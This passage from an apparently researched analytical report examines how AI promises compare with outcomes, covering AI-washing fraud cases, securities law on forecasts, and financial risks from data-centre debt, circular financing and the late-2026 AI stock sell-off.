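Beating also collected 239 public promises and predictions about AI that named a target year. In the oldest, from 1958, the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

According to the article, about 10% of the promises came true on time. That figure makes sense only as a share of the 124 promises for which Beating reports an outcome, because the 13 that came true on time are 5.4% of all 239.

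| Outcome | Promises | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10.5% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4.0% |
| Partly kept | 17 | 13.7% |
| Not kept so far | 89 | 71.8% |
| No outcome reported | 115 | – |

Beating doesn't explain why it left out the other 115 promises. Most of them probably have deadlines that haven't arrived, and leaving those out was right because nobody can yet judge a promise for 2030. If it dropped some for another reason, such as a disputed result, the true success rate could be higher or lower. With late and partial successes included, 35 of the 124 promises (28%) have come at least partly true.

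The article also offers a rule of thumb that something promised in three years may take ten or more. This seems to come from the 89 unkept promises, for which the median wait so far is 3.7 times as long as promised. But that number depends heavily on how old the promises are. For a promise made in 2017 for 2018, the wait is already nine times as long as promised, while for one made in 2023 for 2025 it is only one and a half times as long. Only five promises came true late, taking 1.8 to 3.7 times the promised period, and the chess prediction fell outside that range at 3.9 times. Investors can reasonably expect delays based on this evidence, but they can't use it to predict how long those delays will be.

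The sample also limits conclusions about language models. Of the promises, 95 were about self-driving, and companies kept six of those. Musk made 78, mostly about self-driving, robotaxis and humanoid robots, and kept five on time. The two groups overlap, so together they make up between 40% and 72% of the total. If Beating counted a new promise each time Musk renewed an old one, a single late product could appear as several broken promises.

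Language models may reach customers faster than robotaxis did. A developer can release a better model to millions of people in a day, whereas a robotaxi company needs vehicles and permits for each new city. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons proved too cautious within months.

Beating partly defends the optimists, arguing that an unrealistic timetable brings in money before the technology is ready and that much research would never have been funded without one. On this view, Cruise's losses paid for knowledge that the whole industry can use. That may be true, but GM's shareholders paid for much of it, and Waymo's owners are better placed to profit from it.

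### When people do the machine's work

Ford, GM and Tesla made predictions about autonomy that turned out to be wrong. Other companies have told investors that a product already worked by itself when people were secretly doing the work. This is the clearest form of *AI washing*, which means overstating what AI does in a product or company.

Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app that could supposedly complete a purchase on any shopping website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost total losses. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. They allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors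 in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand.

Presto Automation, a Nasdaq-listed company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. It claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that workers abroad had helped with the vast majority of orders. Presto had advertised that more than 95% of orders needed no human intervention, and later changed this to no intervention by restaurant staff, which did not count help from the workers abroad. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, taking account of its cooperation and poor finances.

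Remote help isn't fraudulent in itself. Waymo uses it and reports every instance to its regulator in California. A start-up can also sensibly do a job by hand at first to find out whether customers want the service. But it breaks the law if it tells investors that software already does the job. This matters to investors financially because a company that needs a person for most orders has costs that rise with its sales, so it can't earn the profit margins of a software company. Investors can check this by asking how many hours of human work, including contractors' hours, go into every thousand orders.

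The best-known story of people posing as an AI is probably false. Builder.ai, a London start-up backed by Microsoft, promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. It went into insolvency in May 2025 after raising more than $450 million. A claim then spread online that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. Former employees told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that this was false. They said the company had a small team working on a real code-generating tool, built on other firms' language models, and that the hundreds of developers it also employed were building customers' apps, not impersonating a chatbot.

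Builder.ai may still have exaggerated how much its AI did. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that people were doing most of the programming that the company credited to AI. But the company's collapse had more to do with revenue. Management cut its figure for 2024 sales from $220 million to about $50 million, and a lender then seized most of the company's cash.

In March 2024 the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed AI abilities they didn't have. Neither case involved hidden workers. The firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle. Such penalties are small compared with what a company can gain by associating itself with AI. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it was moving into AI, and its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. Changing a business plan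 is legal, but the size of the rise suggests why companies might be tempted to exaggerate their AI abilities.

### When does a wrong claim become fraud?

US securities law treats Musk's predicted dates for robotaxis differently from Nate's alleged automation rate. The rate was true or false when Saniger stated it. A forecast concerns events that haven't happened, so investors who sue over one usually have to challenge the speaker's honesty instead. In either kind of fraud suit, they must also show that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor and that the speaker acted at least recklessly.

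A 1995 law makes it harder for investors to win private lawsuits over listed companies' forecasts. A company is protected if it attached meaningful warnings to its forecast, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Companies therefore attach many warnings. GM ended its 2024 announcement about Cruise with 28 numbered reasons why its expectations might prove wrong.

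Tesla has tested these rules twice. The first case concerned Musk's 2017 forecast that the company would soon make 5,000 cars a week. Factory staff had told him that the goal was unreasonable, but an appeals court ruled for Tesla in January 2021. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that the law can protect an ambitious goal even when the goal rests on assumptions about present facts. Another law firm, Proskauer (2021), writes that executives may keep sharing predictions as long as they don't know them to be false.

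In the second case, which was about self-driving itself, investors alleged that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented how safe and capable the company's driver-assistance systems were. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general, or not false when made (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024). The appeals court agreed in December 2025, noting that Tesla had told people the technology needed a "fully attentive driver" (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal*, 2025). That warning made the product sound less autonomous, and it helped protect the company in court. The appeals court refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

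Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, a case that AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) also mentions. Cruise had left the dragging out of a report to federal safety officials, which was a crime whether or not driverless taxis had a future. GM faced no comparable penalty for promising driverless taxis in 2019.

The 1995 law doesn't cover private start-ups such as Nate, and it doesn't restrict cases brought by the SEC. In October 2026 David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). SEC lawyers are looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI and for swindlers who use AI to deceive people on social media, according to Law360's *The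 SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

In a case from the autumn of 2026, the SEC accuses two shell companies of taking $12.5 million from more than 300 people through a supposed AI trading platform, as Romero (2026) reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*. The organisers allegedly impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and sent out fake AI trading signals. If the SEC is right, this was an ordinary investment scam that used AI to attract victims, and it offers little guidance on how the agency would treat a large developer that overstated how much its agents do alone.

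## How could missed expectations turn into financial losses?

AI companies and their suppliers spend and borrow before they know how much customers will buy. If sales then grow more slowly than planned, they still have to pay their bills, and the losses can reach companies that never promised autonomy. Some of this happened in the autumn of 2026, when technology shares fell sharply, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing and investors began to worry about the debt behind the data centres, even though the models kept improving.

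### From a sales forecast to a loan

A developer such as OpenAI estimates how much customers will use its models in a few years, then signs a *compute commitment*, a contract to buy computing capacity in future years. A cloud company borrows part of the cost of building a data centre to fulfil the contract, and its lenders count on the developer's payments. The developer can keep paying only if customers buy as much as it forecast or investors keep giving it money.

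Oracle, a software company that now also builds data centres, is one example. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build the capacity, so its lenders depend indirectly on sales of ChatGPT. On December 4, 2026, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The shares are now worth less than they were before Oracle signed the OpenAI contract.

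Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $637 billion, the figure Fried took from its prospectus, to roughly $800 billion. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would total $64 billion to $80 billion a year. To keep compute spending at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of $133 billion to $167 billion, about two to two and a half times its third-quarter pace. Its quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, so it could get there quickly. But if growth stalled, the $81 billion it raised by selling shares in November would cover only about a year of payments.

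Developers can scale back their plans. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported that by February 2026 the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A smaller plan is safer for OpenAI, but any supplier that had counted on the larger one would get less business than it expected.

Chipmakers can lose orders even while demand for AI keeps growing, because cloud companies buy chips mainly to add capacity. Suppose demand for computing rises from 100 units to 150 in one year, so a cloud company adds 50. It expects demand to grow another 50% the next year, to 225, and plans to add 75. If demand instead grows by 20%, to 180, the company needs only 30 new units. Its order is then 40% smaller than the year before and 60% smaller than planned. If it has already bought all 75, a fifth of its capacity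 is idle. Orders to replace worn-out chips would make the drop smaller.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The figures come from anonymous sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Investors had already been unpleasantly surprised in October by news that the company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

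Missing a revenue target by 20% is more serious for a company that has already contracted for its main cost. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and Landymore puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at $45 billion a year. If revenue fell $12 billion a year short of OpenAI's expectations and it couldn't cut its costs, the cash would run out about seven months sooner.

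OpenAI is therefore in no immediate danger, but its plans assume rising spending, and raising money has become harder. It has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it sought. It hopes to go public in 2027.

Competition explains the stall better than doubts about autonomy. Customers were unenthusiastic about GPT-6.2, and one early tester recommended an Anthropic model over it for programming, although he praised its ability to operate a computer. Google and Amazon also released well-received models within a few weeks, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about 14% in October. OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come first on GDPx, SemiAnalysis's test of professional work. It was therefore hardly worse than its rivals at working alone, but it sold less well.

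Autonomy may still matter indirectly. According to Landymore, insiders blamed the flat revenue on customers not increasing their spending. If GPT-6.2 could do a claims adjuster's whole job, insurers would presumably spend more on it whatever they thought of its style. The stall doesn't affect every part of the business, and advertising can grow without agents that replace workers. OpenAI told Forlini that the annualised revenue of its business division had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly.

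### When a supplier pays its own customer

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends all of that money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares worth $10 billion on paper. But its cash has fallen by the $3 billion it spent making the chips, because the $10 billion it received for them only replaced the $10 billion it had invested.

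The danger is that other investors may expect such sales every year. If they do, and they value the chipmaker at 20 times its profit, the deal adds $140 billion to its market value, ignoring tax. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion of shares, loses the yearly profit and may also lose the $140 billion in market value. These losses far exceed the $3 billion of cash that left the company. Most of the loss falls on people who bought the chipmaker's shares at the higher price.

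The deal works out well if the developer uses the chips to earn money from outside customers and pays for the next order itself. Investors can check for this by comparing what a developer receives from its suppliers with what it earns from everyone else.

Anthropic does well on this test. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips, so the suppliers' money could pay for at most half of the purchase. A year later Anthropic was taking in $17 billion from customers in one quarter, more than both investments combined.

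OpenAI relies more heavily on its suppliers. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. Together, these investments could cover nearly two years of OpenAI's cash use at the 2026 rate. Both suppliers have good reasons to want OpenAI to do well, and its $50 billion of annualised revenue reflects real demand. But if OpenAI struggled, Amazon and Nvidia could lose a large customer and the value of their shares in it at the same time.

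### Chips that lose value before the loan ends

A lender to a data centre usually has a claim on the equipment if the borrower stops paying. This claim protects the lender less if the chips lose value quickly. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan at 9% interest, repayable in five yearly instalments of $2.06 billion. The table compares what the company still owes with the chips' resale value if that value fell by 20% or 40% a year.

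| End of year | Still owed | Chips' value, falling 20% a year | Chips' value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.7 billion | $8.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2 | $5.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $3.6 billion | $5.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 4 | $1.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5 | 0 | $3.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

With the slower decline, the lender could recover its money at any point by selling the chips. With the faster one, a default at the end of the second year would cost the lender $1.6 billion, or 31% of what it was owed, and the owners their entire $2 billion.

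The company could fall short on its repayments even with every chip working and rented out. Suppose the chips earn $3.5 billion after running costs in the first year, and newer chips then push the rent down by 25% a year. By the third year the chips earn $1.97 billion, slightly less than the instalment. Over five years they earn $10.7 billion, just above the $10.3 billion of repayments, so the company could repay everything if it had saved its early surplus, but a fast-growing company has usually spent that surplus on more chips.

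Higher interest rates would hurt this borrower less than a faster fall in rents. An interest rate of 11% instead of 9% would raise its loan payments by about 5%, compared with about 15% on a 20-year loan for a building.

Investors disagree about which column of the table is more realistic. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that chips stay useful for only two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that chips stay useful for longer. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of costly short-notice computing in the third quarter suggests a shortage, so owners of older chips presumably rented them out easily. But the shortage could end quickly if cloud companies finish their new data centres just as demand slows.

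A fixed long-term contract protects a company that rents out AI chips from falling rents, but the company still depends on the customer to pay. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips largely with borrowed money and rents them to AI developers, had signed contracts worth about $22 billion with OpenAI by September 2025. When OpenAI's flat revenue became public, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% in a day.

### The autumn fall in technology shares

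Shares in companies that supply AI data centres peaked in early October 2026 and fell sharply in November. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes the first big drop, on November 5. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reports that by November 19 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had fallen for six days in a row to 8.2% below its October record, amid worries that the AI boom might be over. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports that on November 27 the index was heading for its worst November since 2008, with investors divided between looking for bargains and worrying about AI's costs, borrowing and returns. On December 4 the index was still about 7% below its record.

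Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run language models, fell much further. On November 13, Euronews' *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?* (2026) put its loss at about $1.8 trillion, around 30% of the $5.88 trillion peak given in IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). A larger figure is much less well supported. One German article, *2,7 Billionen Dollar futsch* (2026), put the loss at $2.7 trillion, or 46% of that peak, in about six weeks. No major news organisation appears to have confirmed so large a fall, and Nvidia would have had to lose another $900 billion in little more than a week after the Euronews article.

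Part of the fall was unrelated to AI's capabilities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal that raised fears of Chinese espionage, according to *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Manfredi, 2026). *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (AFP, 2026) reports the first reaction. Huang was back in the job by December 3, when senators questioned him about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips.

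But the scandal can't explain the whole decline. Phillips (2026) calculated in *Nvidia Shares Just Crashed Nearly 30% in Five Weeks* that Nvidia had lost $1.7 trillion by November 10, with only about $430 billion of that lost after Huang published a letter about the affair and the other three-quarters before it. International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (2026) linked a one-day fall of 9.26% in early November to concerns about AI spending, valuations and future profits.

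According to *Nvidia's stock selloff* (Zaidi, 2026), by November 11 Nvidia's shares cost only 12.1 times the profit analysts expected over the next year, the lowest ratio since 2012. At that price, a buyer would earn about 8.3% a year even if Nvidia's profits never grew again. The price therefore doesn't depend on full autonomy or even on growth, but it does depend on cloud companies continuing to buy as many chips as they do now. If they cut their orders in half, the expected profit would not materialize and the shares would turn out to have been expensive.

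#### Interest rates, debt or disappointing agents?

High interest rates hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future. If investors want a 9% annual return, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $42 today. If they want 10%, it is worth less than $39, a drop of nearly 9%, while $100 due next year loses only about 1% of its value. Rates were high in early December, when the US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years and investors thought it almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate within days. Associated Press' *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026) mentions hot inflation data alongside the AI sell-off on November 25.

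On other days, interest rates clearly didn't cause the losses. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026) reports that AI shares fell on November 24 while much of the rest of the market rose. On December 4, technology shares fell by more than 3.8% even though the ten-year rate went down, which should have helped them. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) attributes that day's losses to OpenAI's missed target, new doubts about whether AI will be profitable, and renewed pressure on Nvidia.

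| Company | Business | Share price on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out chips | −12% |
| AMD | Makes chips | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | Makes chips | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | Makes chips | −7.8% |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | −4.5% |
| Anthropic | Develops models | Roughly flat |

The losses fell on companies that sell to OpenAI or to the data centres it rents, so investors seem to have worried about OpenAI's ability to pay. A sudden loss of faith in autonomous agents should have hit Anthropic hardest, since its valuation probably depends on AI replacing labour. But Anthropic may have held steady partly because it would gain some of OpenAI's lost sales, which would partly hide any broader doubts. Nvidia also faced a separate problem, as it was reported to be about to miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

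Anthropic's own shares have moved too much for any single explanation. They went on sale at $83 on November 19, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and rose that day while the rest of the market fell. Within a week they had dropped below $83, but by December 4 they were 45% above it, valuing Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion. A $700 billion change in ten days shows that investors are unsure what the company will earn, so it would be unwise to treat its share price as a precise forecast of anything, including autonomy.

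#### What fund managers feared

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. In its November 2026 survey, the share of managers who held more technology stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share who held fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. This was the biggest drop since 2006, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

Of those surveyed, 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase it. Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose the bonds of those cloud companies and 30% chose private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) adds that 34% called an AI bubble the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month before.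 Rising bond yields had been the top worry in September and October, at 31% to 33%, but only 13% chose them in November. This is further evidence that interest rates were not the main reason for the change of mood.

EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) notes that Reuters linked the cut to worries that data-centre construction could slow after the US midterm elections in early November. None of the reported answers concerns how well agents work alone, though the managers may have had that in mind when they doubted the spending. Despite these doubts, they held more technology stocks than usual and kept only 3.6% of their funds in cash, and just 3% predicted a recession.

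### What officials warned about

Central banks had described these risks a year earlier. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. It thought prices could fall if AI progress ran into shortages of power or data, or if a breakthrough changed how much computing powerful models need.

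Investors had already seen an example of the second risk. In January 2025, the chip supplier Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Nvidia's shareholders lost money because the technology had beaten expectations.

In December 2025 the Bank of England said that deeper links between AI companies and lenders would make a fall in share prices more dangerous to the financial system. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that companies would raise about half of this from outside sources, mostly by borrowing.

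The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less worried at first. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the boom to the dot-com years but said companies were paying for it mostly with their own cash. He expected that a crash would hurt shareholders but might not spread to banks. He also noted that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% in the dot-com boom. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

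The reassuring half of Gourinchas's assessment is now out of date. The United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.6% of its output, so the increase since 2022 must be well above 0.4% of output. The four largest builders' spare cash has fallen to $62 billion a year, which leaves them less room to expand without borrowing. Fund managers now consider those builders' bonds the most likely source of a credit crisis. All four companies are very profitable, so this doesn't mean they are likely to default. But a crash would affect lenders more directly than it would have at the time of his assessment.

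### The dot-com and telecom busts

The usual comparison is the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to recover. Many internet companies had few customers and no profits. Cisco, which sold network equipment, had plenty of customers and profits, so it is a more useful comparison for Nvidia. At the peak, Cisco's shares cost more than 100 times its yearly earnings. They then fell by almost 90% and regained their old price only in December 2025, although Cisco's revenue had roughly tripled. Nvidia's shares cost 12 times its expected earnings, so overvaluation is a much smaller risk, but its earnings could also fall.

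The telecom bust of the same years resembles the data-centre boom more closely, because it involved expensive construction and heavy debt. Telephone companies laid millions of miles of optical fibre, believing the widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold.

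Traffic was growing quickly, but builders who had planned for even faster growth had far too much fibre. By some estimates, they were using 5% or less of it when the boom ended. Prices collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised its customers around $8 billion in loans to buy its products. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales, and its shares fell by about 99%.

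Investors in the internet lost money even though it went on to do nearly everything its promoters had predicted. They had misjudged how quickly demand would grow, and the companies building the internet had borrowed too much to wait for that demand. Investors in data centres could lose money the same way, even if agents eventually do most office work.

Two differences favour today's builders. Their data centres are full, whereas most of the fibre carried no traffic before the crash. The main builders also have other profitable businesses, which WorldCom did not. However, the chips bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete if demand arrives ten years late, whereas fibre from 2000 was still useful decades later.

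### Who would lose money?

Shareholders would lose first, and many of them never chose to invest in AI. Pension savers often own index funds, and large technology companies make up much of the US market. If AI-related companies account for a third of such a fund and lose half their value, the fund falls by about 17% even if other shares hold steady. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as large as the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion.

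Lenders come next, and their risk depends on who borrowed. Alphabet can repay its bonds from the profits of Google's search engine. A loan to a company that owns only chips and a contract with one developer is much riskier. Meta's $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana falls in between. In October 2025 Meta moved it into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta rents the site under leases that initially last four years, and has promised to cover part of any loss in value if it leaves. If it did leave, the project's bondholders, many of whom invest other people's savings, would depend on that promise to limit their losses.

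Cloud companies could lose customers they built computing capacity for. OpenAI accounted for roughly $280 billion of Microsoft's unfulfilled contracts in early 2026. If OpenAI could pay only half, Microsoft would have to find other customers for about $140 billion of computing, probably at lower prices, because other cloud companies would also be looking for customers.

Start-ups would have trouble raising money, and many already spend more than they earn. Their employees often hold shares that they can't sell before a listing, so they could lose their savings and their jobs at the same time. Start-ups that survive could at least rent computing more cheaply.

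Electricity customers could also pay for a bust, even if they never invested in AI. A utility may build power lines and plants for a data centre that later closes, and regulators often let it recover such costs from its other customers. If it spent $3 billion and recovered the money over 20 years with an 8% return, it would collect about $306 million a year, or $153 from each of two million households.

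Regulators can prevent much of this. Under a rule that Ohio approved in 2025, large new data centres must pay the utility AEP Ohio for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. If a data centre kept paying 85% of the cost in the example, each household's share would fall to about $23. The rule also discouraged speculative requests, and AEP Ohio's queue of proposed data centres shrank from 30 gigawatts to 13. But a minimum payment helps only while the data centre's owner can pay, so the utility also needs deposits or guarantees.

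### What might limit the losses?

The largest builders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, can slow down. Cutting capital expenditure by a third from its 2026 level would save them more than $240 billion a year, four times their present free cash flow, and shops, advertisers and office workers would keep paying them. Contracts for future chips and buildings would delay some of the saving. Even so, companies in this position can survive years of disappointing AI sales, unlike most telecom builders when their own sales fell short.

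Suppliers have less protection, because chipmakers lose revenue when Amazon spends less on chips. A spending cut that reassured Amazon's bondholders could therefore be very bad for Nvidia's shareholders, and might make it harder for CoreWeave to borrow.

Some of the assets would keep their value. Land, buildings and grid connections can serve several generations of chips, and the connections are scarce. But at Alphabet, these longer-lived assets account for only about 35% of spending on technical infrastructure. The chips can also run any developer's models, so if OpenAI gave up capacity, Anthropic or a drug company could rent it. Finding a new tenant is easier when one developer loses customers to another, as seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026, than when demand falls short everywhere and every owner is looking for tenants at once.

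Cheap capacity would benefit whoever bought it. After the telecom bust, Google and other companies bought unused fibre for a small fraction of what it had cost to lay, and used it to carry the traffic the original builders had expected.

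## Would investors profit if full autonomy arrived?

Investors in AI companies could lose money even if full autonomy arrived, just as the builders of optical fibre lost money even though the internet succeeded. Agents that did whole jobs unattended would be very valuable, but their sellers would keep much of that value only if they could charge far more than the agents cost to run. Autonomy could also damage other companies the same investors own, and developers might decide their best models are too dangerous to sell.

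### A $100 task sold for $40, then for $5

Suppose an insurer pays an employee $100 to handle a claim, and an agent can do the same work with $3 of computing. The first vendor to offer such an agent has no rivals and charges $40. Other vendors then release agents that are just as good, and the price falls to $5.

| Per claim | Employee | Agent from a single vendor | Agents from many vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
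| Insurer pays | $100 | $40 | $5 |
| Insurer saves | – | $60 | $95 |
| Vendor's gross profit | – | $37 | $2 |

At $5 a claim, the vendor would have to handle 18.5 times as many claims to make the same profit as at $40, and a lower price wouldn't increase the number of storms or car crashes that lead to claims. Demand for other kinds of work could grow a lot, since a small business that would never pay $100 for a contract review might pay $5. But even with ten times as many sales, the vendor would make only $20 in profit for every $37 it made before. The owner of the data centre might do better, because ten times as many tasks need about ten times as much computing.

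The insurer might not keep its $95 for long either. Once its competitors use the same agents, they can cut premiums to win customers, and policyholders end up with most of the saving.

Falling prices would also shrink the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly had in mind. If that figure is what people now earn for the work, the market drops to $12 trillion when agents cost 40% of the wage and to $1.5 trillion when they cost 5%. The lower figure is about what businesses outside China already spend on software.

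### How long can one company stay ahead?

A vendor can charge $40 only until a rival catches up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best Chinese models are often open-weight, so the developer publishes the trained model and anyone with suitable chips can run it. A company that rents out an open-weight model doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it.

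Anthropic's accounts show how far a competitor could undercut its prices. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing to develop future ones. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the running cost. A company with the same running costs and no research to pay for could charge a fifth of Anthropic's prices and still make a profit. If Anthropic had matched those prices without selling more, it would have taken in $3.3 billion, leaving $0.9 billion after running costs to put towards its $9.7 billion research bill.

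Many customers now pay extra for the best model because it makes fewer mistakes. Full autonomy would weaken that reason to pay more. Once several models can reliably handle every insurance claim, an insurer gains nothing from one that can also prove theorems, so it can choose the cheapest.

The lead also changed hands quickly in 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in front but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI construction. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. By November, however, OpenAI's revenue was flat.

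#### Why prices might stay high

Customers may stay with a supplier that no longer has the best model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves every six to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last. It estimates that Claude Code has 54% of the enterprise coding market, and customers have connected it to the systems they use to release software and comply with regulations. An open-weight model doesn't replace those connections. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks its models compared badly, which suggests that many customers didn't leave right away.

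Anthropic's customers could leave, though, often with little or no notice, according to Kahn. At the end of June, they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, so it is partly paying for their loyalty. An agent that could do a software engineer's whole job could also do much of the work of switching suppliers.

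Scarce computing could also keep prices up. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that replacing office workers would take "orders of magnitude" more computing than companies use today. If demand for agents were high and developers bid up the cost of computing for each claim from $3 to $35, the price to the insurer might stay at $40. But the vendor would keep only $5, and the other $35 would go to the owners of chips and data centres. In a shortage, Amazon's or Nvidia's shareholders could therefore profit more from autonomy than Anthropic's, at least until new data centres opened.

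The best hope for a developer's shareholders is that its lead grows. If models do most of the research that produces better models, a company three months ahead could use its better model to pull further ahead. But rivals are trying to do the same, and Amodei wants the law to slow everyone down, proposing that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. An investor using the implied-probability formula should therefore be careful about assigning Anthropic a huge value in a world with full autonomy.

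### When investors sold software shares

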